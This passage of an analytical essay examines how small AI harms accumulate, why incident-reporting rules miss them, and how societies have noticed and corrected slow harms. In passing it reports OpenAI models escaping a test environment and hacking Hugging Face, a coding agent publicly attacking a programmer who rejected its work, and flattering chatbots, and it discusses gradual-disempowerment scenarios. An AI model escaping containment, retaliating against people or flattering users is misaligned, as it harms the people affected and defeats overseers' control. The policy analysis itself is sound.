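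The people who run incident databases know about this problem. Paeth and colleagues work on the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mostly on news reports. One of their hardest cases was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It isn't clear when the algorithm's role began, or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. An editor can record the scandal as one incident or thousands, and neither choice is obviously right.

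Harm to society as a whole is even harder to record. One entry in the database is an allegation that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud most often to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to say that any particular viewer was harmed, but the combined effect may have deepened political division. Paeth and colleagues include such cases but say they are perhaps the most difficult to analyse and compare with others.

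Other harms never get an entry. Hoffmann (2025) used the same database for *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She notes that many harms don't occur in discrete instances, such as the effects of overreliance on AI in education and of AI companions on human relationships. Such harms were outside the scope of her study. She also warns that the database contains too many attention-grabbing cases because it reflects what journalists choose to cover. The scarcity of entries about lost skills is therefore not evidence of whether people are keeping or losing their skills.

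Even a complete record of harms would miss part of this route to catastrophe, because many steps towards gradual disempowerment, such as using software to make permit decisions faster, aren't harms. The record also wouldn't show whether the permit office could still work without that software.

### Harms with many causes

Classifying an incident as AI harm also requires linking it to an AI system. Hoffmann counts a case only if the system's behaviour is directly linked to what happened, while European law accepts a reasonable likelihood of a link. Both standards apply to one case at a time, so they can miss harms that are visible only across many cases.

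Suppose a million people use a companion chatbot, and 1,000 of them would have gone to hospital with depression this year without it. If the chatbot raises that number to 1,100, it has caused 100 serious illnesses. But for any one of the 1,100 patients, the chance that the chatbot was the cause is only about 9%. A company that investigated every case honestly might conclude each time that the chatbot probably wasn't responsible, and report none of them.

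Comparing groups could reveal the harm, because chance alone would rarely move the yearly total by more than about 60. But researchers would need to know how many of these users would have fallen ill without the chatbot. Lonely people may be more likely both to use a companion chatbot and to become depressed, so a simple comparison with non-users could overstate how many illnesses the chatbot caused.

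Paeth and colleagues argue that the answer may be impossible to find even for a single incident, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI. They still support collecting reports, since aviation and cybersecurity investigators also work with uncertainty. Some analysts who use the database label facts as either known or only possible.

### Ten incidents put to the test

Gomez and colleagues tested whether rules for passing incidents on to governments would detect the harms they are meant to detect. They first wrote a set of rules of their own, drawing on AI laws and on established practice in public health, finance and other fields. Assessors work through eight criteria:

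1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Is the incident in an area that existing regulations exclude, such as military use?
3. Did it involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control? If so, it goes to governments at once, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assessors judge them together.
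5. Does the harm belong to a recognised category, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
6. Would containing it require countries to work together?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

An incident can end in one of three ways. Assessors "escalate" it if it requires international coordination, issue an "alert" if it is enough to share information or offer support, and otherwise "discard" it. The researchers applied the rules to ten incidents:

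| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised deepfakes of people without consent | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left its database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
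| Indian police stopped an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI-generated news | Escalate |
| A Russian-linked network planted disinformation for AI models to learn from | Escalate |

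The deepfake and psychological harm cases are the most relevant to accumulation. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group AI Forensics that Grok users made about 6,700 such images an hour at the peak. One image might score 2 or 3 for severity, so assessors judging each image alone would escalate none of them. Nor would they escalate a single conversation with a chatbot. Both cases escalated only because the fourth criterion let assessors group incidents. By contrast, Gomez and colleagues find no rule in SB 53 for adding incidents together, and they say the EU Act mentions harm spreading "at scale" but provides no way to detect a pattern.

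Grouping alone did not settle these two cases, though. An incident must reach level 4 in at least one category of harm to count as severe, and neither case did under the scale's numerical descriptions. Each scored 3 in several categories, but the scale has no method for combining scores. It also has no suitable description for emotional dependence or loss of dignity. Gomez and colleagues escalated both cases anyway, noting that regulators had clearly treated the harm as severe. That may well have been right, but it relied on the assessors' judgement as well as the rules.

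The evidence of psychological harm is also harder to interpret than the number of images. Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis and mania. Any group of several hundred million people would include many with such conditions, so the figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. Gomez and colleagues also mention reports of hospitalisations and deaths, which are better evidence that some harm occurred but don't show how common it is.

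These tests revealed four features of current rules that lead officials to miss harm. They include judging each incident only on its own and applying rules designed for events to ongoing conditions, which have no clear start or end. Many rules also require confirmed harm, but a developer who sees its model help with a weapon may never learn what the user did next.

Some thresholds are also difficult to apply. A developer can't easily search its records for breaches of "fundamental rights". SB 53's figures are easy to check, but they would exclude a cyberattack that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users without killing anyone or doing $1 billion of damage.

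Lower thresholds wouldn't fully solve this, because a threshold depends on agreed definitions and data. OpenAI counts users with risk factors for mental illness, while Anthropic estimates how often conversations could disempower people. These measures overlap but can't be added together. Also, for most kinds of incident, almost no one but the developer can see the danger early.

Ten incidents are too few to show how often real rules fail, and other assessors might have judged some cases differently. The test does show that the same conduct can count as severe or trivial depending on whether assessors judge it as a whole or in pieces.

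### Counts without a denominator

Even if companies reported every small harm, regulators would struggle to interpret the total. Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that a count of harms means little without the number of occasions on which harm could have occurred. Suppose a regulator receives 100 reports one year and 200 the next. If the number of uses rose from one million to four million, the rate fell from 100 reports per million uses to 50, and the systems became safer.

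Santoro thinks self-driving cars largely avoid this problem, because American regulators know both the number of crashes and the miles driven. Nobody knows how many deepfakes people make or how many hiring decisions AI influences. In hospitals, it isn't clear what to count. Suppose AI contributed to harm in 10 of the 1,000 patients whose care involved it. While treating all 1,000, doctors responded to 5,000 AI recommendations, and the systems produced 200,000 outputs, most of which nobody saw. The rate of harm is 1 in 100 patients, 1 in 500 recommendations or 1 in 20,000 outputs.

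Even a good rate of harm per use can mislead about accumulation. In Santoro's terms, the products in the example above became twice as safe per use, but the total harm each year doubled. In the earlier model of slower recovery, the level at which damage settles would also double, unless people got better at repairing it. A society could move towards a breakdown while each product became safer. To detect this, officials would need to know the total harm and the speed of repair, and incident reports usually include neither.

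Regulators often don't know how many incidents have occurred. In November 2026, the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

McGregor founded the AI Incident Database expecting companies to contribute, but eight years later few do. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he explains that a company that carefully documents how its product hurt someone creates evidence that person could use in a lawsuit. Many companies keep bug reports and user complaints instead, which serve some of the same purposes without calling anything a harm. Wei and Heim describe the same conflict in other industries. People report more freely when the aim is to learn than when a report could lead to a fine, so few reporting systems support both learning and punishment.

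### Why slow harms attract less attention

Li, Jiang and Liu, who gave the earlier example of the over-sympathetic chatbot, use the term "trajectory neglect" for the wider tendency to underestimate harms that depend on a history of use. This happens because safety work concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents.

They give three causes. The first is salience. A report or news story can quote a dangerous answer, but a gradual loss of confidence leaves nothing comparable to show. The second is attribution. If someone becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, the chatbot may have contributed, or the person may have turned to it because they were already isolated. The third is measurement. A tester can check in seconds whether a model reveals a dangerous recipe, but to study a change in someone's judgement, researchers have to decide what to measure, for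 how long and compared with what.

Two experiments that Li and colleagues cite show how difficult such measurement is. In one, researchers assigned chatbot users different kinds of conversation and followed them for four weeks, but the assignments made no significant difference to the outcomes measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they might have done worse anyway. In the other, three weeks of conversations with a flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real-world social interactions. Incident reports would have missed both results, because no single reply had to be harmful.

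Li and colleagues conclude that testers shouldn't declare a system safe for long-term use just because they found no unacceptable reply in a sample. That is sound advice even if slow harms turn out to be rare. Their broader claim, that safety work neglects such harms, is less well supported, because their position paper doesn't measure how much attention different risks receive. They also say that a harm can be important even if it is hard to see, but each suspected slow harm still needs its own evidence that it is important.

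### The case for judging one incident at a time

Defenders of per-incident rules can reply that these laws address a different danger, so missing accumulated harm isn't a flaw in them. In SB 53, California's legislature listed its concerns as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. For a biological attack, it makes sense to ask how many people a single incident could kill.

Per-incident rules are also easier to enforce. A company can work out whether its model injured someone, and a court can decide whether the company reported it in time. If a law required companies to report their contribution to a decline in public trust, they would not know how to comply, and prosecutors could not prove a violation. Identifying an incident also helps establish who can fix the fault. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists clear accountability as one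 purpose of incident reporting.

Adding up small harms can produce absurd totals. If a software fault wastes one minute for each of a billion people, the total is about 1,900 years, or nearly 24 lifetimes of 80 years, even though nobody has died and few of those people will remember the fault the next day. This method could make any popular product look catastrophic. Applying a harm threshold to each incident prevents such inflation, but it also excludes small harms whose total matters.

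Gomez and colleagues acknowledge a related difficulty with ongoing harms. If an ongoing harm counted as an incident, it would require escalation every day, and officials would soon stop paying attention. Gomez and colleagues suggest watching instead for abnormal changes in the rate of harm, as banks do with fraud.

The existing rules can also miss the kinds of incidents they were written to cover. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue that OpenAI may not have had to report this under the laws of California, New York or Illinois, which define reportable incidents identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm, and the fourth applies only if the model used deception in a way that demonstrated a materially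 greater risk of catastrophe. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers the breach reportable under European law but warns that similar breaches may not be.

A defender could reasonably want to close these gaps before attempting something as hard as measuring public trust. McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents because governments already know how to collect data on them and companies resist less. The advice is practical, but security incidents are among the least useful kinds of incident for detecting a slow loss of skill or oversight.

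Incident reports can still help detect slow harms if the reporting threshold is low and the same people see all the reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the American aviation regulator's reporting systems, which makes trends much easier to see. The European Commission's draft guidance also lists early warning of harmful patterns among its aims. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the AI Office will now receive serious incident reports itself for some AI systems. It could notice similarities that separate national authorities might miss, but only among incidents that companies classified as serious.

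Lawmakers can also act on an accumulating harm without a threshold. In 2026 the EU banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, partly because such systems "enable abuse at scale". The ban takes effect in December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Nobody first had to show that a single image was a serious incident. But each image had an identifiable victim who could complain, and there may be no such victim when the public slowly loses a skill or its habit of checking machines.

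## Would societies notice and correct in time?

Incident reports are only one way a society finds out that something is going wrong. People also complain, strike, sue, vote and talk to journalists. If they respond early and strongly enough, small harms from AI will not add up to a catastrophe, even if official records capture those harms poorly.

A society that notices damage late or responds slowly may not correct it in time, as the earlier model of slower recovery illustrates. In that model the repair rate halved, and damage rose from 10 units and passed the breaking point of 15 in the 14th period because nobody responded. Suppose instead that people notice once damage exceeds 12 units, in the fifth period, and start restoring the old repair rate. If they succeed within eight periods, damage peaks just below 15 and falls back towards 10. If they take nine, the system breaks before they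 finish. If they don't notice until damage exceeds 14, in the tenth period, they have three periods to restore the rate.

### Resistance and backlash

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the best-known gradual scenarios leave out society's corrective response. He finds that every feedback loop in Kasirzadeh's perfect storm and in the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe makes matters worse. He thinks a slide into catastrophe "without meaningful opposition" is unlikely, because disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance, and he describes several social mechanisms that could change the course of events.

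People respond to what they believe AI is doing, which may differ from what it does. A bank can fail because its customers wrongly think it is failing, and Jedlička expects beliefs about AI to have similar power. If a company dismisses staff after a bad business decision, for example, the public may wrongly direct its anger at AI. Beliefs can also make people act before a harm arrives. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of superhuman AI disrupts society enough to redirect or even stop the technology.

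Anger has more effect once people organise. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and other workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to limit studios' use of AI. Many of the people whose jobs AI now threatens are skilled professionals, and Jedlička thinks they may be better able to organise than earlier workers were.

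Countries will also adopt AI at different speeds. The European Union has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, and China's government tightly controls companies and public debate. Jedlička therefore doubts that all societies would decline together. Countries that kept their engineers could help the others recover.

Personal relationships with AI could lead people to support it or oppose it. Some will grow attached to AI companions and defend them. Others will feel that machines restrict their freedom and rebel, a response psychologists call reactance. Jedlička imagines "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals" fighting over the technology.

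Lock-in makes correction harder. Britain settled a commercial battle over the width of railway tracks with an Act of Parliament in 1846, and most of its railways still use the width Parliament chose. Early decisions about AI could be just as difficult to reverse.

Jedlička overstates how passive people are in the scenarios he criticises. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens resist surveillance and societies partly recover between setbacks. Kulveit and colleagues also consider revolt but expect automated security forces to contain it. They disagree with him mainly about whether resistance would work.

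Resistance often works because people can withhold something others need. The Hollywood writers' strike won limits on AI because studios still needed writers. Troops put down the Luddites, who had much less to bargain with. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI will make workers and soldiers less necessary, protest will be most effective early, when the harm is still small and fewer people are angry.

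Jedlička accepts that conflict can also do damage, since a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades and some conflicts over AI could turn violent. His criticism therefore makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it doesn't make a good outcome seem much more likely. He also warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but that doesn't guarantee they will escape the next one, and some risks become clear only after a technology is entrenched, as happened with fossil fuels.

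### Time to adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a different reason for optimism. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which transformed society over decades. A new AI model can appear overnight, but companies then have to build products with it, people have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change. Electric power brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines.

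Caution slows adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 cases where software is used to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they might commit another crime. Most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. A more complex system for detecting sepsis in hospital patients looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

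Some of their evidence is out of date. They cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Two years later, Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code. This shows that adoption can be fast where the users are experts and few outside rules apply, though an AI company is a poor guide to hospitals and courts. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the essay, disputes that advanced AI would spread slowly. Narayanan himself limits the argument in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), where he defends it "unless and until" there is a sudden break with the past, for instance because AI systems start improving themselves.

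Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, slow harms such as lost trust, a declining free press, growing inequality and the weakening of democracy matter far more than a machine takeover. They compare this view with Kasirzadeh's, but put more blame on ordinary commercial incentives and less on attackers. They consider these risks extremely serious but "unlikely to be existential". Their main precedent is the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions and inequality, and then socialism in response. That supports the idea that societies push back, but industrial workers had bargaining power because factories couldn't run without them.

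*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) favours building resilience before anything goes wrong. This policy was first presented as a defence against catastrophic risks, but the guide says its role in "more diffuse risks" should have been clearer too. The guide notes how badly people predict AI's social effects. Few had expected chatbots to feed some users' delusions, while the widely predicted AI manipulation of elections had not materialised. Societies therefore need to be good at responding to problems they didn't foresee.

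Narayanan and Kapoor say governments are neglecting resilience. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), they call American policy on it "underwhelming" and blame a government in which too many people can block a decision. They also say their argument about slow adoption applies to effects on jobs but not to deliberate misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company first. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), by Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, calls resilience the most neglected defence and says institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose.

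Slow adoption gives people more time to respond, but it can also make a problem harder to see. If a hospital's doctors lost half their diagnostic skill in a month, people would notice, but if the same loss took 20 years, each new group of doctors might think the current standard was normal.

### When the means of correction weaken too

Both optimistic arguments assume that people can see a problem, understand it and make somebody act. Recordings help people see it, skilled professionals help them understand it, and human oversight lets them act. If AI weakens these abilities, people will notice problems later and take longer to respond. The evidence so far doesn't show a lasting loss of any of these abilities, so societies can probably still correct mistakes, but they might be less able to after decades of heavy reliance on AI.

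Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that attention to vivid events would speed up this loss. He imagines governments that rely on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI able to do most intellectual work, to filter information and allocate money. Emotional, short-term crises get the most attention, and each takes staff and funds from long-term work. An economist who forecasts slow dangers leaves because emergencies keep interrupting the work, and an analyst moves to the crisis team. After enough crises, the government can no longer plan without AI. By then the AI systems follow outdated values, and few people have the expertise to challenge them.

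In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Standard safeguards, such as ways for people to contest decisions, delay this to between 25 and 35 years. But the simulations don't use field data, and the result depends on his assumption that institutions will keep treating human judgement as an expense to cut. The loss of prevention staff is the most believable part, because even without AGI, any government office can take money from a long-term budget to pay for an emergency.

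People may also overlook the problem because they expect another institution to solve it. One of the researchers behind *Gradual Disempowerment* later compared many of his conversations about the paper to a shell game, because listeners kept moving the solution somewhere else. When he said that automation could take away people's economic power, they replied that the state would redistribute the money. When he explained why a state might stop needing its citizens, they said that culture and democracy would restrain it. When he raised doubts about culture, they went back to economics or government. Each answer was reasonable alone, but all three institutions could weaken for the same reason, that they no longer needed people.

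He also described a "flinch", in which clever people followed the argument and then changed the subject to a more familiar danger, such as a sudden takeover. Others said future AI would solve the problem.

These are one person's impressions of his own conversations, and he called them subjective. Readers who replied online offered simpler explanations. They said that some people hear a short summary, think it is wrong and move on, and that others are too busy to study a long argument. One reader wanted a detailed account of how democracy would fail before accepting that it would. Expecting another institution to step in is also sensible when that institution is independent and powerful, as courts sometimes are.

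### Three slow harms that people noticed

Automated debt notices in Australia, lead in petrol and antibiotic resistance all did damage gradually, and in each case somebody gave an early warning.

| Harm | Early warning | Main corrections | Delay | What forced action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | Government legal advice, 2014 | Government stopped the practice in 2019 | 5 years | A court case it was likely to lose |
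| Leaded petrol, United States | Scientists' objections, 1925 | First national limits in 1973, ban for road vehicles in 1996 | 48 to 71 years | Smog rules and blood tests |
| Antibiotic resistance | Alexander Fleming's warnings, 1945 | British limits on farm use in 1971, wider EU ban in 2006 | 26 to 61 years, and unfinished | Outbreaks and evidence from farms |

Robodebt was the nickname of an automated scheme for accusing welfare recipients of having claimed too much. It used simple arithmetic, not AI, to spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which they had truthfully reported earning nothing. The government then demanded money back unless the person could prove the calculation wrong.

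Government lawyers advised in 2014 that the law didn't allow debts based on averaging alone. The scheme began the next year, and by early 2017 people were protesting publicly. That year a tribunal member ruled in individual cases that such debts were unlawful. An appeal would have led to a ruling on the whole method, but the government didn't appeal and kept sending notices to everyone else.

The Australian government stopped relying on income averaging alone to calculate welfare debts under its Robodebt scheme in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. By then it had demanded at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each on average. In 2020 it agreed to refund the money it had collected, and a royal commission condemned the scheme in 2023. Repayment couldn't undo all the harm, as two mothers told the commission that their sons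 had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

This case supports both sides. Protesters, legal aid lawyers and a court eventually corrected the government, as Jedlička would expect. But stopping the practice took years, even though hundreds of thousands of people knew something was wrong and one minister could have ended it in a day.

American companies began adding lead to petrol in 1923 to make engines run more smoothly. At a government conference in 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that poisoning would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be almost everywhere before the public noticed. An official committee found no good grounds for a ban and recommended more research. For the next four decades, the lead industry paid for most of that research.

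This changed after the geochemist Clair Patterson found in the 1960s that Americans had far more lead in their bodies than was natural, and after new laws against smog led carmakers to fit catalytic converters. Lead destroys these converters, so petrol stations had to sell unleaded fuel. Regulators also began limiting lead in petrol for health reasons in 1973. A national survey later found that average blood lead levels had fallen by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, in step with the use of leaded petrol. This strengthened the case for much tighter limits. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in 2021.

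American institutions had half a century to respond to leaded gasoline, so time alone was not enough. The people best placed to study its harm were profiting from it. The eventual correction was partly luck, because catalytic converters were introduced to reduce other pollutants but happened to require unleaded gasoline.

Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in 1945 that patients who took too little of it would breed resistant bacteria. Britain reacted quickly at first and made penicillin prescription-only in 1947. But doctors prescribed more and more antibiotics, and farmers fed them to healthy animals to make them grow faster. Britain restricted this use in 1971, after outbreaks of resistant infections had killed infants. The EU banned all antibiotics for growth promotion in 2006. Resistant infections still directly caused more than a million deaths worldwide in 2021.

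Denmark showed that some of the damage can be reversed. In 1995, about 73% of samples of one gut bacterium from Danish chickens were resistant to a drug that farmers used to promote growth. Denmark banned the drug that year, and by 2000 the figure was about 6%. In pigs, however, removing the original pressure was not enough, as with hysteresis. Resistance hardly changed until farmers also cut back on a second drug, because the bacteria carried resistance to both together.

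Societies can act faster. Chemists warned in 1974 that gases in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and governments agreed to limit them 13 years later, soon after scientists found a hole over Antarctica. All these examples favour the optimists in one respect, because slow harms that nobody has noticed can't be included.

### What drew a response in 2026

Fear about AI safety dominated public debate in September 2026. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, attributes this to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sinha writes that safety concerns have taken over the debate at least once a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments.

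Much of the debate about regulation was also about single events. Herbosch's article for the Institute for Law & AI uses the Hugging Face case to test European reporting rules, and adds two other incidents from May and June, one of them a breach of an Australian government health portal. The European Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents that autumn.

Lawsuits over chatbots followed a different pattern. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself, and other families later sued too. In November 2025, seven lawsuits alleged that OpenAI's ChatGPT had contributed to suicides or delusions. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several of the earlier cases in January 2026. That same month, a California law took effect that requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express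 suicidal thoughts. The legislature had acted within about a year of the first of these lawsuits.

In 2026, many small cases also led the EU to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The reaction that year is therefore good evidence that societies respond to repeated harms with visible victims, but weak evidence about how they respond to harms without visible victims, such as the slow loss of a skill.

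### When correction comes in time

Correction in time requires a visible signal, somebody with the power to act on it, and damage that people can still undo.

For a society to correct an accumulating harm, some signal has to reveal the whole problem. Hundreds of thousands of Australians each knew about their own debt, but a legal finding that income averaging was unlawful applied to all of the debts at once. Lead had been in people's blood for decades before scientists outside the industry measured it and compared it with petrol use. To reveal a loss of human skill or oversight, a measurement would have to work even while the machines are performing well.

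Whoever notices a harm also needs the authority to stop its cause. A court could rule against the Australian government, and one American regulator could set limits for every refinery. Nobody has similar power over antibiotic use worldwide, and each doctor and farmer gains from using the drugs while everyone shares the loss. Competition between AI companies and between countries creates the same difficulty. But people can still correct some of the harms without a global agreement. An aviation regulator can require its pilots to practise without automation, and a hospital can keep testing its doctors.

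How long a society can wait to correct a harm depends on how long the damage stays reversible. Australia could refund Robodebt payments years later because it had records of who had paid. Ending the use of leaded petrol protected later children but couldn't undo the harm lead had done to earlier ones. In the example of 1,000 experts whose profession stops training successors, a correction as slow as Robodebt's would come while 875 of them were still working. If the correction took 48 years, as the first American limits on lead in petrol did, the last expert would have retired eight years before it came.

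## How could accumulation be measured and stopped in time?

Slow harm from AI calls for measurements that reveal it as clearly as blood tests revealed the harm from leaded petrol. Regulators and researchers in finance, medicine and ecology have developed several methods that could help, though few have been tried on AI.

### Grouping failures with a shared cause

Banks in the European Union already have to add up some of their small computer failures. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law for financial firms, requires them to report major incidents to their regulators. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) counts several minor incidents as one major incident if they occurred at least twice within six months, apparently share a root cause, and together meet the criteria for a major incident. Firms have to check for this every month,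 though the smallest are exempt.

Suppose a bank with a million customers uses an AI system to screen payments, and the system locks 30,000 customers out for an hour, which costs the bank €30,000. Unless it involves a malicious break-in, a failure in a critical service counts as major only if it crosses at least two thresholds, such as affecting more than 100,000 customers and costing more than €100,000. This failure crosses neither. But if the same fault recurs three more times within six months and affects different customers each time, the four failures together affect 120,000 people and cost €120,000, so they count as major and the bank has to report them.

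A similar rule for AI incidents would make the electricity company in the grid story report its short outages once their total was large enough. But a fault that recurred every seven months would never count. Each firm also groups only its own incidents, so if 50 hospitals used the same model and each had one similar failure, none of them would have anything to group.

Gomez and colleagues adapted DORA's rule for their test of AI incidents. Their version can group incidents from different companies, and the shared cause can be a technical fault, a capability of the models, or the context in which people use the models. They acknowledge that matching incidents across companies is difficult.

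Grouping also misses a decline that hasn't yet caused a failure. The EU regulation counts the "recovery of lost or impaired skills" among the costs of an incident, but leaves out the routine cost of keeping skills up to date. A bank whose staff had forgotten how to process payments by hand would record that loss only after a failure forced it to retrain them.

### Watching for abnormal changes

Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring for ongoing harms that don't occur as separate incidents. Banks monitor fraud this way. They expect to lose some money every month and raise the alarm only when losses exceed a set tolerance.

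For AI, companies and regulators would first agree on categories of harm, so that figures from different developers could be compared. Developers would then measure these harms continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. Finally, regulators would set tolerances, and a sudden spike, a sustained rise or too many cases in one category would trigger a report. Gomez and colleagues warn that if regulators skip the earlier steps, each developer will in effect choose its own baseline. They concede that there are still too few recorded AI incidents to establish reliable baselines.

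A regulator that compares harm with a recent average can miss a slow increase, because the average rises too. Suppose severe cases start at 100 per million conversations and increase by 2% a month. If the regulator compares each month with the average of the previous 12 and raises the alarm at a 20% increase, it will never raise the alarm, because each month is at most about 13% above that average. After five years the rate will have more than tripled, to 328 per million. With a fixed baseline of 100, the regulator would have raised the alarm after ten months.

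Fixed baselines have drawbacks too. Products, users and methods of detecting harm all change over five years, and those changes may explain some of the apparent increase. The baseline may also be set too late, as it would have been for the airline pilots in the simulator study, who already relied on automation.

Another option is to base the tolerance on what people need instead of on past performance. The Bank of England, for example, requires financial firms to decide at what point a disruption to an important service becomes intolerable. A hospital could decide that it must always be able to treat emergencies within an hour without AI. Managers might still relax such a limit gradually, as NASA's did with damage to the shuttle's O-rings, unless someone outside the organisation has to approve each change.

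### Finding harmed groups through complaints

Li and colleagues point out that a steady average can hide serious harm to a small group. They add that searching through many groups can produce unreliable findings, because some will look unusual by chance.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test that can measure accumulation. It compares a group's share of the complaints about a system with its share of the system's users. If people over 65 make up 4% of a bank's loan applicants but 10% of those who complain, they are over-represented by a factor of 2.5.

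They might simply complain more readily than others. Dai and colleagues show that

relative risk ≥ β/b

where β is the factor by which the group is over-represented, and b is the most by which its ratio of complaints to actual harms could exceed the average. If b is 1.25, the over-65s face at least twice the average risk (2.5/1.25). The complaints themselves don't reveal b, so researchers have to estimate it from other data or assume a value.

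The test runs again after each new complaint, with a threshold strict enough to limit false alarms. Dai and colleagues tried it on 2021 US reports of myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle) after COVID-19 vaccination. Of 29 groups defined by age and sex, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 first. Depending on its settings, it would have done so after 34 to 111 reports, between late February and late April. Dai and colleagues think this might have been faster than the studies that identified the problem at the time. But someone would already have had to suspect myocarditis, perhaps from doctors' reports on individual patients.

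Mortgage refusals were a harder test case. Dai and colleagues used real loan data but had to simulate the complaints. There were 115 groups, many of them small, and at the strictest setting some versions of the test had raised no alarm after 40,000 complaints.

Because the test compares groups, it can't detect a harm that affects everyone equally. Each group's share of the complaints would stay the same even if the total grew tenfold. The test also depends on people noticing that something has gone wrong, and someone whose judgement has slowly weakened may see nothing to complain about. It is better suited to uneven harms, such as those from a chatbot that is mainly dangerous for teenagers.

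Even when people complain, organisations may not look for patterns across the complaints. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) observes that many reporting systems aren't designed to combine reports, and that they seem to have achieved little beyond handling individual cases.

### Adding up small effects in environmental law

American environmental law tried to deal with accumulation before the damage occurred. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. Regulations from 1978 also required agencies to consider "cumulative impact", the combined effects of their own project and other past, present and reasonably foreseeable projects, no matter who carried them out. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Cumulative impact* (2010) says this can result from "individually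 minor but collectively significant actions taking place over a period of time".

The White House's Council on Environmental Quality, which wrote the regulations, gave the example of San Francisco Bay, where decisions by more than 400 agencies may affect a single mile of the delta. It noted that in 1982 William Odum called such damage "the tyranny of small decisions", the phrase Kahn had used about the railway to Ithaca.

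A similar rule for AI could reveal dangers that separate reviews miss. Suppose ten welfare offices automate their claims, and each plans to borrow staff from the other nine if its system fails. Each plan might seem sensible when reviewed alone, but a cumulative review would show that if all the systems failed together, no office would have staff to lend.

In practice, many of the environmental reviews were weak. The Council's handbook, *Considering Cumulative Effects Under NEPA*, says agencies had devised their own methods, "with mixed results". *Cumulative effects analysis to inform public land management in the United States* (2026) examined reviews by the Bureau of Land Management in Alaska and Colorado. The reviews often considered cumulative effects but rarely gave the methods, sources or scope of the analysis, although their analysis of air quality was consistently more detailed. Legal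 challenges had mostly been to reviews that left out cumulative effects altogether, which may have encouraged officials to mention these effects without measuring them.

Even a thorough review didn't have to stop a project, because NEPA requires agencies to consider environmental effects but doesn't dictate what they decide.

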